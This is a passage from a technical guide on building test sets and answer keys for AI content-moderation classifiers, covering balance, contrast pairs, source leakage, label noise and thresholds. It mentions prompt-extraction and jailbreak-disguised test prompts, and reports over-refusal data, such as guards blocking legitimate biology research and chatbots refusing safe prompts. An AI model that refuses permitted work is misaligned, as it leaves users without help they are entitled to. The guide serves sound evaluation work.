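When a test set mixes tasks, the proportion of each can decide which classifier ranks higher. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran two of Meta's classifiers on public datasets of attacks and harmless text. Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information from a system. PromptGuard 2, which Meta built for attacks, flagged 36.7% of the harmful requests and 100% of the extraction attempts. On a set with equal numbers of the two, PromptGuard 2 would lead by 68% to 56%. If three quarters of the items were harmful requests, Llama Guard would lead by 77% to 53%. The rest of this section is about content moderation.

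### Two kinds of balance

"Balanced" can mean that a test set has as many safe items as harmful ones, or that every harm category has the same number of items. A set can have one kind of balance without the other. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 45% of the items are safe, but they all come from one source.

A test set can be half safe items and still give no information about false alarms in a particular category. Suppose a set has 800 harmful items, 100 in each of eight categories, and 800 safe items that are all requests for recipes or travel tips. A classifier that flags every mention of suicide would have a false-alarm rate of zero on this set. If the evaluator replaced the safe half with 100 safe items on each of the eight topics, including questions about suicide from worried parents and researchers, the same classifier would flag all 100 safe items about suicide. Its false-alarm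 rate would be 12.5% overall and 100% in that category.

In practice, false alarms do cluster in certain types of prompt. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots refuse too much, using 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250, or 6.4%. Thirteen of the 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, so GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the prompts of that type. It fully refused none of the prompts in seven of the ten types.

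### A grid of 1,600 items

The categories should come from the deployer's policy and from the people who apply it. To build *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) listed 59 candidate features of hateful and harmless language, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate. They kept 29, dropping humour, for example, because neither the interviewees nor the literature agreed on when a joke is hateful. A deployer can do this on a smaller scale by asking its own moderators which decisions they find hard and which ones users appeal.

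The grid below shows a test set for an imaginary general-purpose chatbot. The set has eight categories, each with 100 harmful and 100 safe items, and each cell stands for 50 items. The numbers are illustrative.

| Category | Explicit harm | Implicit harm | Safe, close to a harmful item | Safe, ordinary message on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Open hatred of a religious group | A remark that its members belong in a zoo | The same remark, quoted to condemn it | A question about the religion's history |
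| Harassment | Insults aimed at a colleague | A "friendly" note meant to humiliate her | Her complaint, quoting the insults | Advice on giving critical feedback |
| Violence | A direct threat | A hint that the sender knows someone's route home | A plan to beat a friend at a boxing game | A question about crime rates |
| Suicide and self-harm | A message urging someone to hurt themselves | A message that everyone would be happier without them | A message urging them to get help | A question about prevention |
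| Sexual content | A pornographic story | The same story told in euphemisms | A medical question with the same vocabulary | A question about contraception |
| Weapons | A request to buy a gun illegally | The same request in slang | A question about making a weapon in Minecraft | A question about hunting licences |
| Fraud | A request for a phishing e-mail | A request for a "reminder" that looks like a bank's | A request for a warning about such e-mails | A question about refunds for victims |
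| Privacy | A request for a stranger's home address | A request to work out where a photo's owner lives | A request for a public office's address | A question about data protection law |

Explicit harm is easier to collect than implicit harm, because a keyword search finds it, and it is also easier to detect. On HateCheck in 2020, Perspective recognised between 96% and 99% of the explicitly derogatory sentences and 85% of the implicit ones. One of the research models recognised 89% to 91% of the explicit sentences and 71% of the implicit ones. Without a fixed split between explicit and implicit items, the recall in each category would partly depend on its share of explicit items.

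The evaluator should report the two safe columns separately because they measure different things. Safe items that closely resemble a harmful one test whether a classifier can detect what makes the other item harmful. Ordinary messages on the topic better show how often it will wrongly flag normal users who raise it. Since most traffic touches none of the eight topics, a deployer may also want a separate batch of everyday messages unrelated to them.

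Within each cell, the evaluator should vary the source, length, format and language. Crossing three sources with two lengths, two formats and two languages gives 24 combinations, or about two items each in a cell of 50, which is impractical. Separate quotas are enough, for example 30 single messages and 20 conversations, with the same quotas for harmful and safe items. Format alone can change the results. In Poly-Guard, Kang and colleagues compared conversations with single statements and instructions, leaving out five very weak classifiers. Of the remaining 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. If most harmful items were conversations and most safe ones were single messages, a classifier could rank higher because it handles one format well.

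Some items, such as a threat containing a racial slur, fit several categories. A workable rule is:

- Before testing, give each item one home category, the one that the policy treats as most serious.
- Count the item towards that category's quota only, and once in any total.
- Record the other categories as secondary labels, and accept any of them if the test also scores the category name.

Some test builders avoid the problem, for example by using non-overlapping categories like those in *Shieldstral*. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead kept an item only if at least two of three language models chose the same category for it. They removed even items that all three models considered harmful if each model chose a different category. The filter removed 4.8% of the specialist items. It keeps the categories clean, but probably removes some messages that combine several harms,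 which a deployed classifier will have to handle.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of a harmful and a safe item that share topic and wording but differ in what makes one of them harmful. HateCheck has 18 tests with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones, and its builders made each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible. "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants", for instance. The table shows how often two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, flagged four kinds of sentence:

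| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a protected group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Praise for a protected group | Not hateful | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Negated hate, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 96.2% | 3.8% |

Perspective caught nearly all the open hatred but also flagged most of the sentences that opposed it. SiftNinja looks much better on the last three rows, but only because it hardly flagged anything. Seeing this requires both halves of the pairs. The results are six years old, so they illustrate the method rather than the services' current quality.

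XSTest applies the same idea to questions for a chatbot. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process (a running program) with one about killing a person. Its ten types are based on why a safe prompt sounds dangerous, such as figurative language or a fictional setting, so an evaluator would have to sort the prompts again by harm category to use them in the grid. The set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, because in the types about discrimination and privacy one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast for two safe ones. All the prompts are single English sentences, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the unsafe ones are not a comprehensive safety test.

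The rewriting step that Kang and colleagues used for Poly-Guard keeps the topic of a harmful text but reverses its intent, which yields far more pairs than people could write by hand. However, only the safe items went through this extra step, which may have left traces in their style. *Shieldstral* avoids this imbalance by having a language model rewrite one harmless text into both members of the pair. Its negative items are harmful in a neighbouring category, though, so an evaluator would have to adapt the method to get safe ones.

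Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the classifier judges both members correctly. Suppose classifier A flags both members of half the pairs and neither member of the rest, because it reacts only to the topic. Classifier B flags a random half of all items. Both have a recall of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, but A gets no pairs right and B gets about a quarter. In general, with recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of correct pairs lies between r − f, or zero if that is negative, and the smaller of r and 1 − f. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, the share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so reporting it adds information beyond the two rates.

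### When the source gives away the answer

If the harmful items in a test set come from a collection of jailbreaks and the safe ones from office e-mails, a classifier can get a high score by recognising e-mails. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured the severity of this problem in 18 datasets that other researchers often combine. Six contain only malicious items and five only harmless ones. A simple classifier used a language model's internal activity to identify which dataset a text came from, and was right 96.6% of the time.

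Fomin then trained detectors on the same kind of internal data and tested them in two ways. The usual method, which tests on new items from the same datasets as the training items, gave an AUC of 0.996. In the stricter method, Fomin left one whole dataset out of training, tested on it, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. On one dataset that was half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% with the usual method and 69.1% with the stricter one.

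That last result shows that mixing harmful and safe items within each source doesn't fully solve the problem. Recognising the source may not have caused the drop, though. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC barely changed, possibly because other features carried the same information. The safest conclusion is that a score on familiar sources is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

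A guard model that never trained on any of the sources can't have memorised which ones are harmful, but it can still benefit if the harmful items share a style it associates with attacks. Such a difference in style can easily arise, as ExpGuard's data show. To get harmful prompts, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a technical term and asked for requests of one or two sentences. They made the safe prompts by turning Wikipedia articles into instructions. They also gave GPT-4o sample prompts to imitate. In the finance samples, all ten safe prompts begin with "describe", "explain", "outline" or "discuss", compared with three of the ten harmful ones.

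ExpGuard, trained on data from this process, has an F1 of 93.3% on the prompts in the matching test set, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard. Without the specialist training data, its F1 falls to 85.3%, so nearly all of its lead depends on those data. Some of the gain surely comes from real knowledge of finance, medicine and law, but some could come from familiarity with how the two kinds of prompt were made. This test set can't show how much comes from each.

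Before testing any guardrail classifier, an evaluator can check for such clues by training a simple program to predict the label from length, punctuation, format and opening word alone. If half the set is harmful, the program should be correct about half the time. If its accuracy reaches 70%, the evaluator should find out which feature reveals the label and balance it across the harmful and harmless examples.

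### Real, hand-written and generated items

Evaluators can get items from three places, and each has a different weakness:

| Origin | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages | High, including slang, typing errors and odd requests | Low, because rare harms stay rare | High for rare categories, plus privacy checks |
| Hand-written | Moderate, often short and tidy | High | High per item |
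| Generated | Depends on the model and its instructions | High for topic, lower for style | Low per item, but people still have to check labels |

ToxicChat is the best-known set of real messages to a chatbot. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 queries from a public demonstration of the open chatbot Vicuna, whose users had been told that their messages might be published. Of these queries, 7.1% are toxic. The set's realism matters, since a small language model trained on six older toxicity datasets had an F1 of 43% on ToxicChat, compared with 72% for the same model trained on ToxicChat's own training half.

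Filling the grid with such messages would be slow. At a toxicity rate of 7.1%, collecting 800 harmful items would take more than 11,000 queries, even if those items were spread evenly over the categories. If fraud made up 2% of the harmful messages, finding 100 fraud examples would take about 70,000 queries.

Lin and colleagues saved about 60% of the labelling work by screening the messages with Perspective and treating those with very low scores as non-toxic. In a trial, this would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. The shortcut is reasonable for a dataset of this kind, but it biases the labels towards Perspective's scores. If another classifier correctly flags a toxic message that Perspective scored very low, the evaluator will record a false alarm.

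The screening also means that "ToxicChat" can refer to two different tests. Lin and colleagues scored classifiers only on the messages that people had read. Artificial Analysis used all 5,083 prompts in the test half. The benchmark table in *Shieldstral* lists 2,853 prompts, roughly the number that people had read. About 13% of the messages that people had read are toxic, compared with 7% of the whole set, so the same classifier would have a different F1 on each.

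WildGuardMix has the opposite strengths. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) divided 13 kinds of harm into narrow topics and had GPT-4 write requests on each. GPT-4 also wrote safe requests, some modelled on XSTest's ten types and others on sensitive but harmless subjects. The researchers then disguised some of the requests as jailbreaks, using two to seven tricks taken from real conversations. They disguised both safe and harmful requests, so a jailbreak style alone doesn't reveal the label. Real messages would be very hard to balance in this way.

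Only 2% of the training items come from real conversations, and 11% come from people who wrote them for earlier datasets. The test set's 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies all come from the generated part. They are useful for testing whether a classifier detects harm in disguised prompts, but less reliable for predicting how it will perform with ordinary users.

Real messages are best for ordinary safe items and common harms, hand-written pairs for the distinctions that matter most under the policy, and generated items for rare categories, so a deployer will usually need all three. Within each category, the harmful and safe items should have a similar mix of sources, even if this means generating some safe messages when plenty of real ones are available.

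### Near-duplicates and unpublished items

Near-duplicates make a test set look larger than it is. Rao and colleagues removed generated prompts that shared too many three-word sequences with another prompt, using a cut-off of 0.5. Choi and colleagues instead represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers and removed items whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9, which also catches paraphrases with few words in common.

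Either method can break up a contrast pair by treating its two members as duplicates. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have six different three-word sequences between them and share three, an overlap of 0.5. The evaluator should therefore search for duplicates separately among the harmful items and the safe items, and keep or remove both members of a pair together. Sentences made from templates need similar care. HateCheck filled 460 templates with different groups and slurs to produce 3,495 of its original 3,901 sentences. These sentences are useful for comparing how a classifier treats different groups, but they test far fewer than 3,495 distinct phrasings.

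The last step is to keep part of the set unpublished. Developers can train on public items, and even honest use of a public test changes what it measures. After the release of an early version of XSTest and other criticism of Llama 2, Meta removed the standard instructions that had made the model refuse so many safe prompts. That was an improvement, but XSTest was no longer an independent check on Llama 2.

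With the grid above, the evaluator could publish 50 harmful and 50 safe items per category and hold back the same number, keeping both items of a pair in the same half. If a classifier later does much better on the published half, overlap with its training data is a likely explanation. Testing a hosted moderation API means sending the hidden items to its provider. The evaluator should check whether the provider stores them or may train on them, and replace some items after each round.

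### What specialist sets reveal

General test sets contain little of the language that professionals use. ExpGuard's test set has 964 items in finance, 771 in medicine and 540 in law, built around technical terms. In one example, a user asks how to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in the assumed value of an asset. A classifier that doesn't know the term may see nothing wrong with helping to conceal them. The table compares F1 scores on these prompts with scores on OpenAI's general moderation dataset, in percent:

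| Classifier | General | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 79.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Azure | 80.6 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 79.2 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.1 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 72.0 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |

The first four score within two points of each other on the general set, but their scores range from 0 to 74 on the finance set. WildGuard ranks last on the general set but first on all three specialist sets. Choi and colleagues see severe limitations in the hosted services. That is a fair warning to a bank planning to rely on one, but the narrow coverage of Azure and ShieldGemma probably explains much of the gap.

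The medical and legal labels are also less certain than the finance labels. Co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the others. Even in finance, one published example of a harmful prompt is a question about how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which isn't always illegal, according to the accompanying explanation.

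Matching safe items are especially important in biology, where legitimate research and dangerous work share a vocabulary. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a test of six guard models on 33 tasks with a concealed biosecurity risk and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of safe items let through. It caught 25 of the 33 risky tasks but also flagged 22 of the 40 legitimate ones. It was therefore correct on 43 of the 73 tasks, while a program that flagged nothing would have been correct on 40.

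The refusals clustered around tasks that named diseases. Five of the six guards refused tasks about Salmonella, malaria, multiple sclerosis and meningitis, and four refused one about a diagnostic test for Ebola. Over three runs of each task, Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate work and three times to risky work. It mostly flagged the risky tasks as "code interpreter abuse", which LatchBio attributes to the scripts and data files in them. Judged by recall alone, the model would have seemed competent in biology.

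The test is small, and most guards were not built to process long genetic sequences like the ones it contains. WildGuard sometimes repeated itself endlessly instead of giving a verdict. Two guards received a written biosecurity policy. The other four applied their own categories, and of these only Llama Guard 4's explicitly mention biological weapons. The exact ranking is therefore weak evidence, but a laboratory planning to deploy one of these guards for its researchers would have good reason to reconsider.

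Language needs the same attention as subject matter, and translating an English test set is not enough. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with tests adapted to each. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. The tests for disguised spelling also had to be redesigned for Arabic and Mandarin.

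The language a policy is written in can also affect a classifier's scores. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai that began with 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers judged chatbots' replies, and the team turned the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and stereotyped assumptions, into guardrail policies in English and Farsi. The guardrails scored replies differently under the English and Farsi versions, even though the content was identical. An evaluator who tests a classifier that takes a written policy in several languages should therefore run the same items under each version.

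Some of the Mozilla.ai criteria could not be judged from the text alone. For example, a classifier that sees only the text can't detect that a reply refers an asylum seeker to an organisation that doesn't exist, or cites a law that is no longer in force. Such items belong in a separate set for guardrails that can search the web. When 35 conference participants compared judges with and without search tools, the verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case a search exposed a factual error that the judge without search had passed.

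## Deciding the correct label for each test item

A classifier's measured error rates depend on both its verdicts and the test labels, because a wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error and a wrong verdict count as correct. Whether a label is wrong depends on the policy.

### One message, two correct labels

Suppose a user types an obscene insult at a chatbot and asks for nothing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from Astroware AI, discusses such a message. HaloGuard's policy covers requests for dangerous or illegal help, so the correct label is "safe". The same message is harmful under a policy against abusive language, like the one behind the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX.

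One policy may allow an insult that another prohibits. If classifier A flags the insult and classifier B lets it through, A has raised a false alarm under the first policy, and B has missed harm under the second. Each label is correct under its own policy, so the evaluator has to choose a policy, normally the deployer's, before anyone starts labelling.

A change of policy can change the correct labels for a large part of a test set. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses posts from the platform RedNote, which 20 expert moderators labelled under a policy on hostility between men and women. When the policy changed, 10,000 posts (20% of the total) got new labels. A classifier that applied the old policy perfectly would be 80% accurate under the new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share of unsafe images ranges from 0% under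 the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing.

### Who or what assigns the labels

Trained annotators with a written policy are usually the best source because they can point to the rule behind each label, but they are slow and expensive. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled every post using the categories of the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged unsafe 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's moderation system had labelled. They also judged unsafe 34.6% of a group of "near-moderated" posts that the system had left unlabelled, so an answer key copied from Bluesky's labels would have been very different.

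A majority vote removes many careless errors. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy on items that most people misjudge, so adding annotators won't correct a shared misreading of the policy. If each of the three has only a 40% chance of being right on such an item, the majority is right 35% of the time.

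Language models are much cheaper than human annotators and can apply a long policy to thousands of items. But different models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between several of them is weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. Their disagreements still show which items people need to review, as people did for 12,327 items in GuardZoo.

The cheapest way to label test items is to use an existing classifier's scores. RealToxicityPrompts uses scores from Perspective and counts a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. A test on this dataset therefore partly measures agreement with Perspective. If Perspective wrongly gave a harmless sentence a score of 0.6, a classifier that correctly lets the sentence through is marked as having missed a toxic one.

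Perspective's scores for the same text have also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in the dataset in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. Measured against the 2023 ratings, the 2020 ratings have a recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.53, for an F1 of about 0.68.

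The change also affected published rankings of language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark, and 24 of the models changed rank on its main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

This matters for Harsh and colleagues' ranking of guard models, which draws most of its items from RealToxicityPrompts. Many of the items labelled safe are borderline, so a modest change in Perspective's scores could change their labels to harmful. Nobody will be able to update the labels with new Perspective scores after the service closes on 31 December 2026, a date given in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

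### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two labellers who both guess at random will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If both label half the items as harmful, p_e is 0.5, and agreement on 95% of items gives a kappa of 0.90.

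The same raw agreement can give a much lower kappa when harm is rare. If both labellers flag 5% of items, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. Kappas from a balanced test set and from live traffic are therefore hard to compare.

Hu checked the Safety-Flag labels using gpt-5.5 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, which had kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. Because the sample was balanced, these kappas mean that gpt-5.5's labels differed from the Safety-Flag labels on about 8 of the 150 items, and Claude's on about 10.

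On Aegis, the two models had much lower kappas with the labels, but Hu reports a kappa of 0.91 between the models. Among the 25 Aegis items, that amounts to about one disagreement between the models and four or five with the labels. The labels may be wrong on those four or five items, or the models may share a view that the Aegis annotators would reject. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, so a person would have to read the items alongside the Aegis policy.

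*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.79, measured by kappa, among three annotators who labelled chatbot replies under a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons. This shows that the annotators applied the policy fairly consistently, but it is not evidence that a deployer with a different policy would want the same labels.

### Random errors shrink gaps, shared errors can reverse them

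Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A classifier with true accuracy a then matches the label in two situations: when both are right and when both are wrong. With only two possible labels,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% appears to score 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% appears to score 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The better classifier still scores higher on average, but detecting the smaller gap takes more test items. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) derives the same factor for a different measure and warns that label errors related to a model's score could enlarge a gap instead.

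Simulations also suggest that random label errors rarely change rankings much. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of language models across countries, flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, based on observed disagreement rates. The average correlation between the original and simulated rankings was between 0.93 and 0.98. The researchers note that this does not rule out systematic bias.

Even random labelling errors can badly distort the separate error rates when harmful items are rare. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 50 of them harmful, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 140 items are labelled "harmful", but 95 of them are safe. A perfect classifier would flag only the other 45, so its measured recall would be 0.32. On a balanced set with the same share of wrong labels, it would be 0.90.

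Errors that a classifier shares with the labeller are more likely to distort a ranking than unrelated errors. Suppose a language model labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Classifier A makes 50 errors and classifier B makes 100, so A is better. A's errors are unrelated to the labeller's, and only about 5 fall on items the labeller also got wrong. B comes from the same model family as the labeller and tends to make the same mistakes. When B and the labeller make the same mistake, B's answer is scored as correct.

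| Errors that B shares with the labeller | Measured accuracy of A | Measured accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (expected by chance) | 86% | 82% |
| 30 | 86% | 86% |
| 50 | 86% | 90% |
| 80 | 86% | 96% |

B scores higher than A once it shares more than 30 of its 100 errors with the labeller. In the last row, B appears to be 10 points better, although it makes twice as many errors. Adding more items labelled in the same way would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

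An evaluator should therefore avoid labelling test items with a classifier being tested, a model from the same family, or a model that supplied training labels for one of the classifiers. Labelling with two unrelated models is a useful check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of systems that identify the intended meaning of a word, compared corrections from one proprietary and one open model and found them nearly identical. The models helped select items for review, but people set the final labels on those items. Even unrelated models may have learned similar biases, so people should also check a random sample of the items the models agree on.

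### What relabelling does to published results

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly corrected labels can affect a comparison. Three people relabelled a sample of items that had been counted as errors by the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model. They had master's degrees in technical subjects and knew about language models, but the paper doesn't describe them as trained moderators. They saw the model's prediction and explanation while deciding. They agreed 93.8% of the time, and otherwise the majority decided.

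These are the F1 scores on prompts before and after the corrections, in percent. GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering.

| Test set | Labels | GuardReasoner (8B) | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Original | 78.8 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| ToxicChat | Corrected | 90.0 | 77.9 | 54.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | Original | 72.0 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | Corrected | 83.4 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
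| Weighted average of six sets | Original | 81.1 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Weighted average of six sets | Corrected | 89.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 |

On OpenAI's dataset the order of the three reverses, and GuardReasoner goes from last to first. On ToxicChat the order stays the same, but GuardReasoner's lead over GPT-4o grows from 5 points to 12.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, but we can estimate the number from the ToxicChat scores. The test has 2,853 prompts, about 13% of them toxic. Raising GuardReasoner's F1 that far would take about 75 to 95 changed labels if each change turned one of its errors into a correct answer. That is about 3% of the test, but roughly half of the model's errors.

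Some of the original labels were probably wrong, since GPT-4o's scores also rose. But those scores aren't independent evidence, because GuardReasoner was trained on reasoning generated by GPT-4o. The procedure also favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators read its reasoning before deciding and reviewed only items on which it had lost points. Any of its answers that matched a wrong label were therefore not reviewed and still counted as correct.

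*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an image-recognition study, shows how much wrong labels can affect measured accuracy. The study first accepted additional correct answers while still giving credit for the original labels, even wrong ones. The best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. On a set of images where the study also removed credit for wrong labels, the same model's accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. On that set, 26% of the answers previously marked wrong were now marked correct, while 13% of those previously marked correct were now marked wrong. Across the study's 103 models, rankings changed less than accuracy. The original and corrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

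The HaloGuard report, like the GuardReasoner corrections, rechecks labels only where the model failed. It reviewed 1,420 failures on its English benchmark against HaloGuard's own policy and classed 731 of them (51.5%) as benchmark mislabels. Changing those labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9% to 95.3% and cut its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The report describes the new figures as conservative because unresolved cases still count as failures. But the corrected F1 could just as well be too high, because some of the items the model appeared to get right may also be mislabeled.

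Many of the "mislabels" also look like differences of policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists a request for a joke about men and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as safe prompts that the benchmark wrongly labels harmful. A deployer running a chatbot for children might well prefer the benchmark's labels. The team judged 77% of the apparent misses to be mislabels, compared with 3% of the false alarms. This pattern would result if the team's policy were more permissive than the benchmark's, or if the annotators were over-cautious.

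A fairer way to correct the labels is to have reviewers recheck a random sample of all items, plus those on which the classifiers disagree. The reviewers see the policy but not the classifiers' verdicts. The evaluator then scores every classifier again, publishes the old and new labels, and reports how many labels changed in each direction.

### A separate answer key for each provider

Since providers' policies differ, an evaluator could label every item separately for each provider, using that provider's documentation. The software company TrueFoundry did this in its published comparison. The argument for this is that a classifier shouldn't lose points for following its policy. If HaloGuard's policy treats a bare insult as safe, for example, counting its "safe" verdict as a miss doesn't measure how well the model works.

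The drawback is that the scores no longer measure the same thing. Suppose a test has 100 hateful items, 100 fraudulent ones and 200 safe ones. A narrow classifier's policy covers only hate, and a broad classifier's policy covers both harms. The figures are invented:

| | Narrow classifier | Broad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hate items flagged | 85 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Fraud items flagged | 5 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
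| Safe items flagged | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Accuracy with separate keys | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy with one shared key | 70.0% | 86.3% |

With separate answer keys, the narrow classifier scores higher because its key labels all 100 fraud items as safe. The five it flags count as false alarms, although a deployer would want them flagged. In the extreme case, a product whose policy prohibited nothing could score 100% by never flagging anything. The keys also depend on how the evaluator interprets each provider's documentation.

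Separate answer keys for each product are useful for testing whether it does what its maker promises. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests something similar for image classifiers by keeping the image fixed and changing only the policy so that the correct answer flips. Several of the models gave the same verdict under both policies. Such failures are useful to know about, but a buyer can't tell from them which of two products would stop more fraud.

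When choosing between products, it is better to score them all against one set of labels based on the deployer's policy, and to note separately what each provider's policy covers. The notes should also record what a provider's policy expressly allows, such as the insult, because the provider is unlikely to start flagging it in the next version.

A shared key can omit category names. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored nine guard models only on "safe" or "unsafe" because the taxonomies varied between models and datasets. This avoids penalising a model for using a different name for the same harm. The taxonomies can still differ on what counts as unsafe, so the coverage notes remain necessary.

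### What to do with disputed items

When annotators disagree, the evaluator first needs to find out why. Asking each annotator which rule they applied usually makes this clear. If one of them overlooked an exception or misread the message, a third person can settle the disagreement, because the policy determines the correct label.

Sometimes the policy is vague. Annotators can't tell whether a rule against "medical advice" covers a question about sleep habits. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare startup that allows general wellness explanations but refuses diagnoses, a distinction that would settle how to label the sleep question. The deployer should clarify the rule and have the affected items relabelled before anyone sees the classifiers' results.

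If the policy still gives no clear answer, forcing a label creates false precision. Several test builders leave such items out. Hu dropped ToxiGen statements with the middle score on a five-point toxicity scale. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a harm category that only a minority of annotators had ticked counts as neither present nor absent. Exclusion gives a cleaner measure of performance on clear cases, but it also makes the test easier and can change the ranking. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are disputed:

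| | Clear items | Disputed items, majority label | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| Classifier B | 92% | 75% | 88.6% |

A leads by 3 points when the disputed items are excluded. Including them puts B slightly ahead, but only if the majority labels should be treated as correct.

The best solution is to keep disputed items in a separate group. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test set for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, removes items with conflicting labels from its main benchmark but keeps them for auditing. It also recommends publishing any later decisions about those labels as a separate version, so that earlier results stay comparable. A "needs caution" label, like the one in Machlovi and colleagues' taxonomy, can serve a similar purpose if the evaluator doesn't count it as "harmful" or "safe" in the scores without saying so.

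The share of disputed items that each classifier flags is more useful than its accuracy on them. If A flags 20% and B flags 70%, B will block far more borderline messages, and a deployer can read a few dozen of them to decide whether it wants that.

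## Thresholds, prompts and other settings for each classifier

Once the test items have labels, the evaluator has to decide how to run each classifier. Most have settings that change which items they flag, and a single setting can affect the results more than the choice of product.

### How each output becomes a yes or no

| Classifier | Output | Who sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | An overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category | OpenAI for the flags, the customer for any rule based on the scores |
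| Azure AI Content Safety, called directly | A severity level for each category | The customer |
| Azure's filters around hosted OpenAI models | A blocked or completed request | Microsoft by default, but the customer can change it |
| Bedrock Guardrails | A confidence level and an action for each category | The customer, through the filter strength |
| Open-weight guard model | A word such as "unsafe", with a probability behind it | Whoever runs the model |

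OpenAI's guide doesn't give the score thresholds that trigger its flags. It suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the scores as signals for the customer's own policy. An evaluator can therefore test the flags as provided or set new thresholds on the scores. The easiest new rule is to apply one threshold to the highest category score, but a score of 0.4 for harassment may not mean the same as 0.4 for violence.

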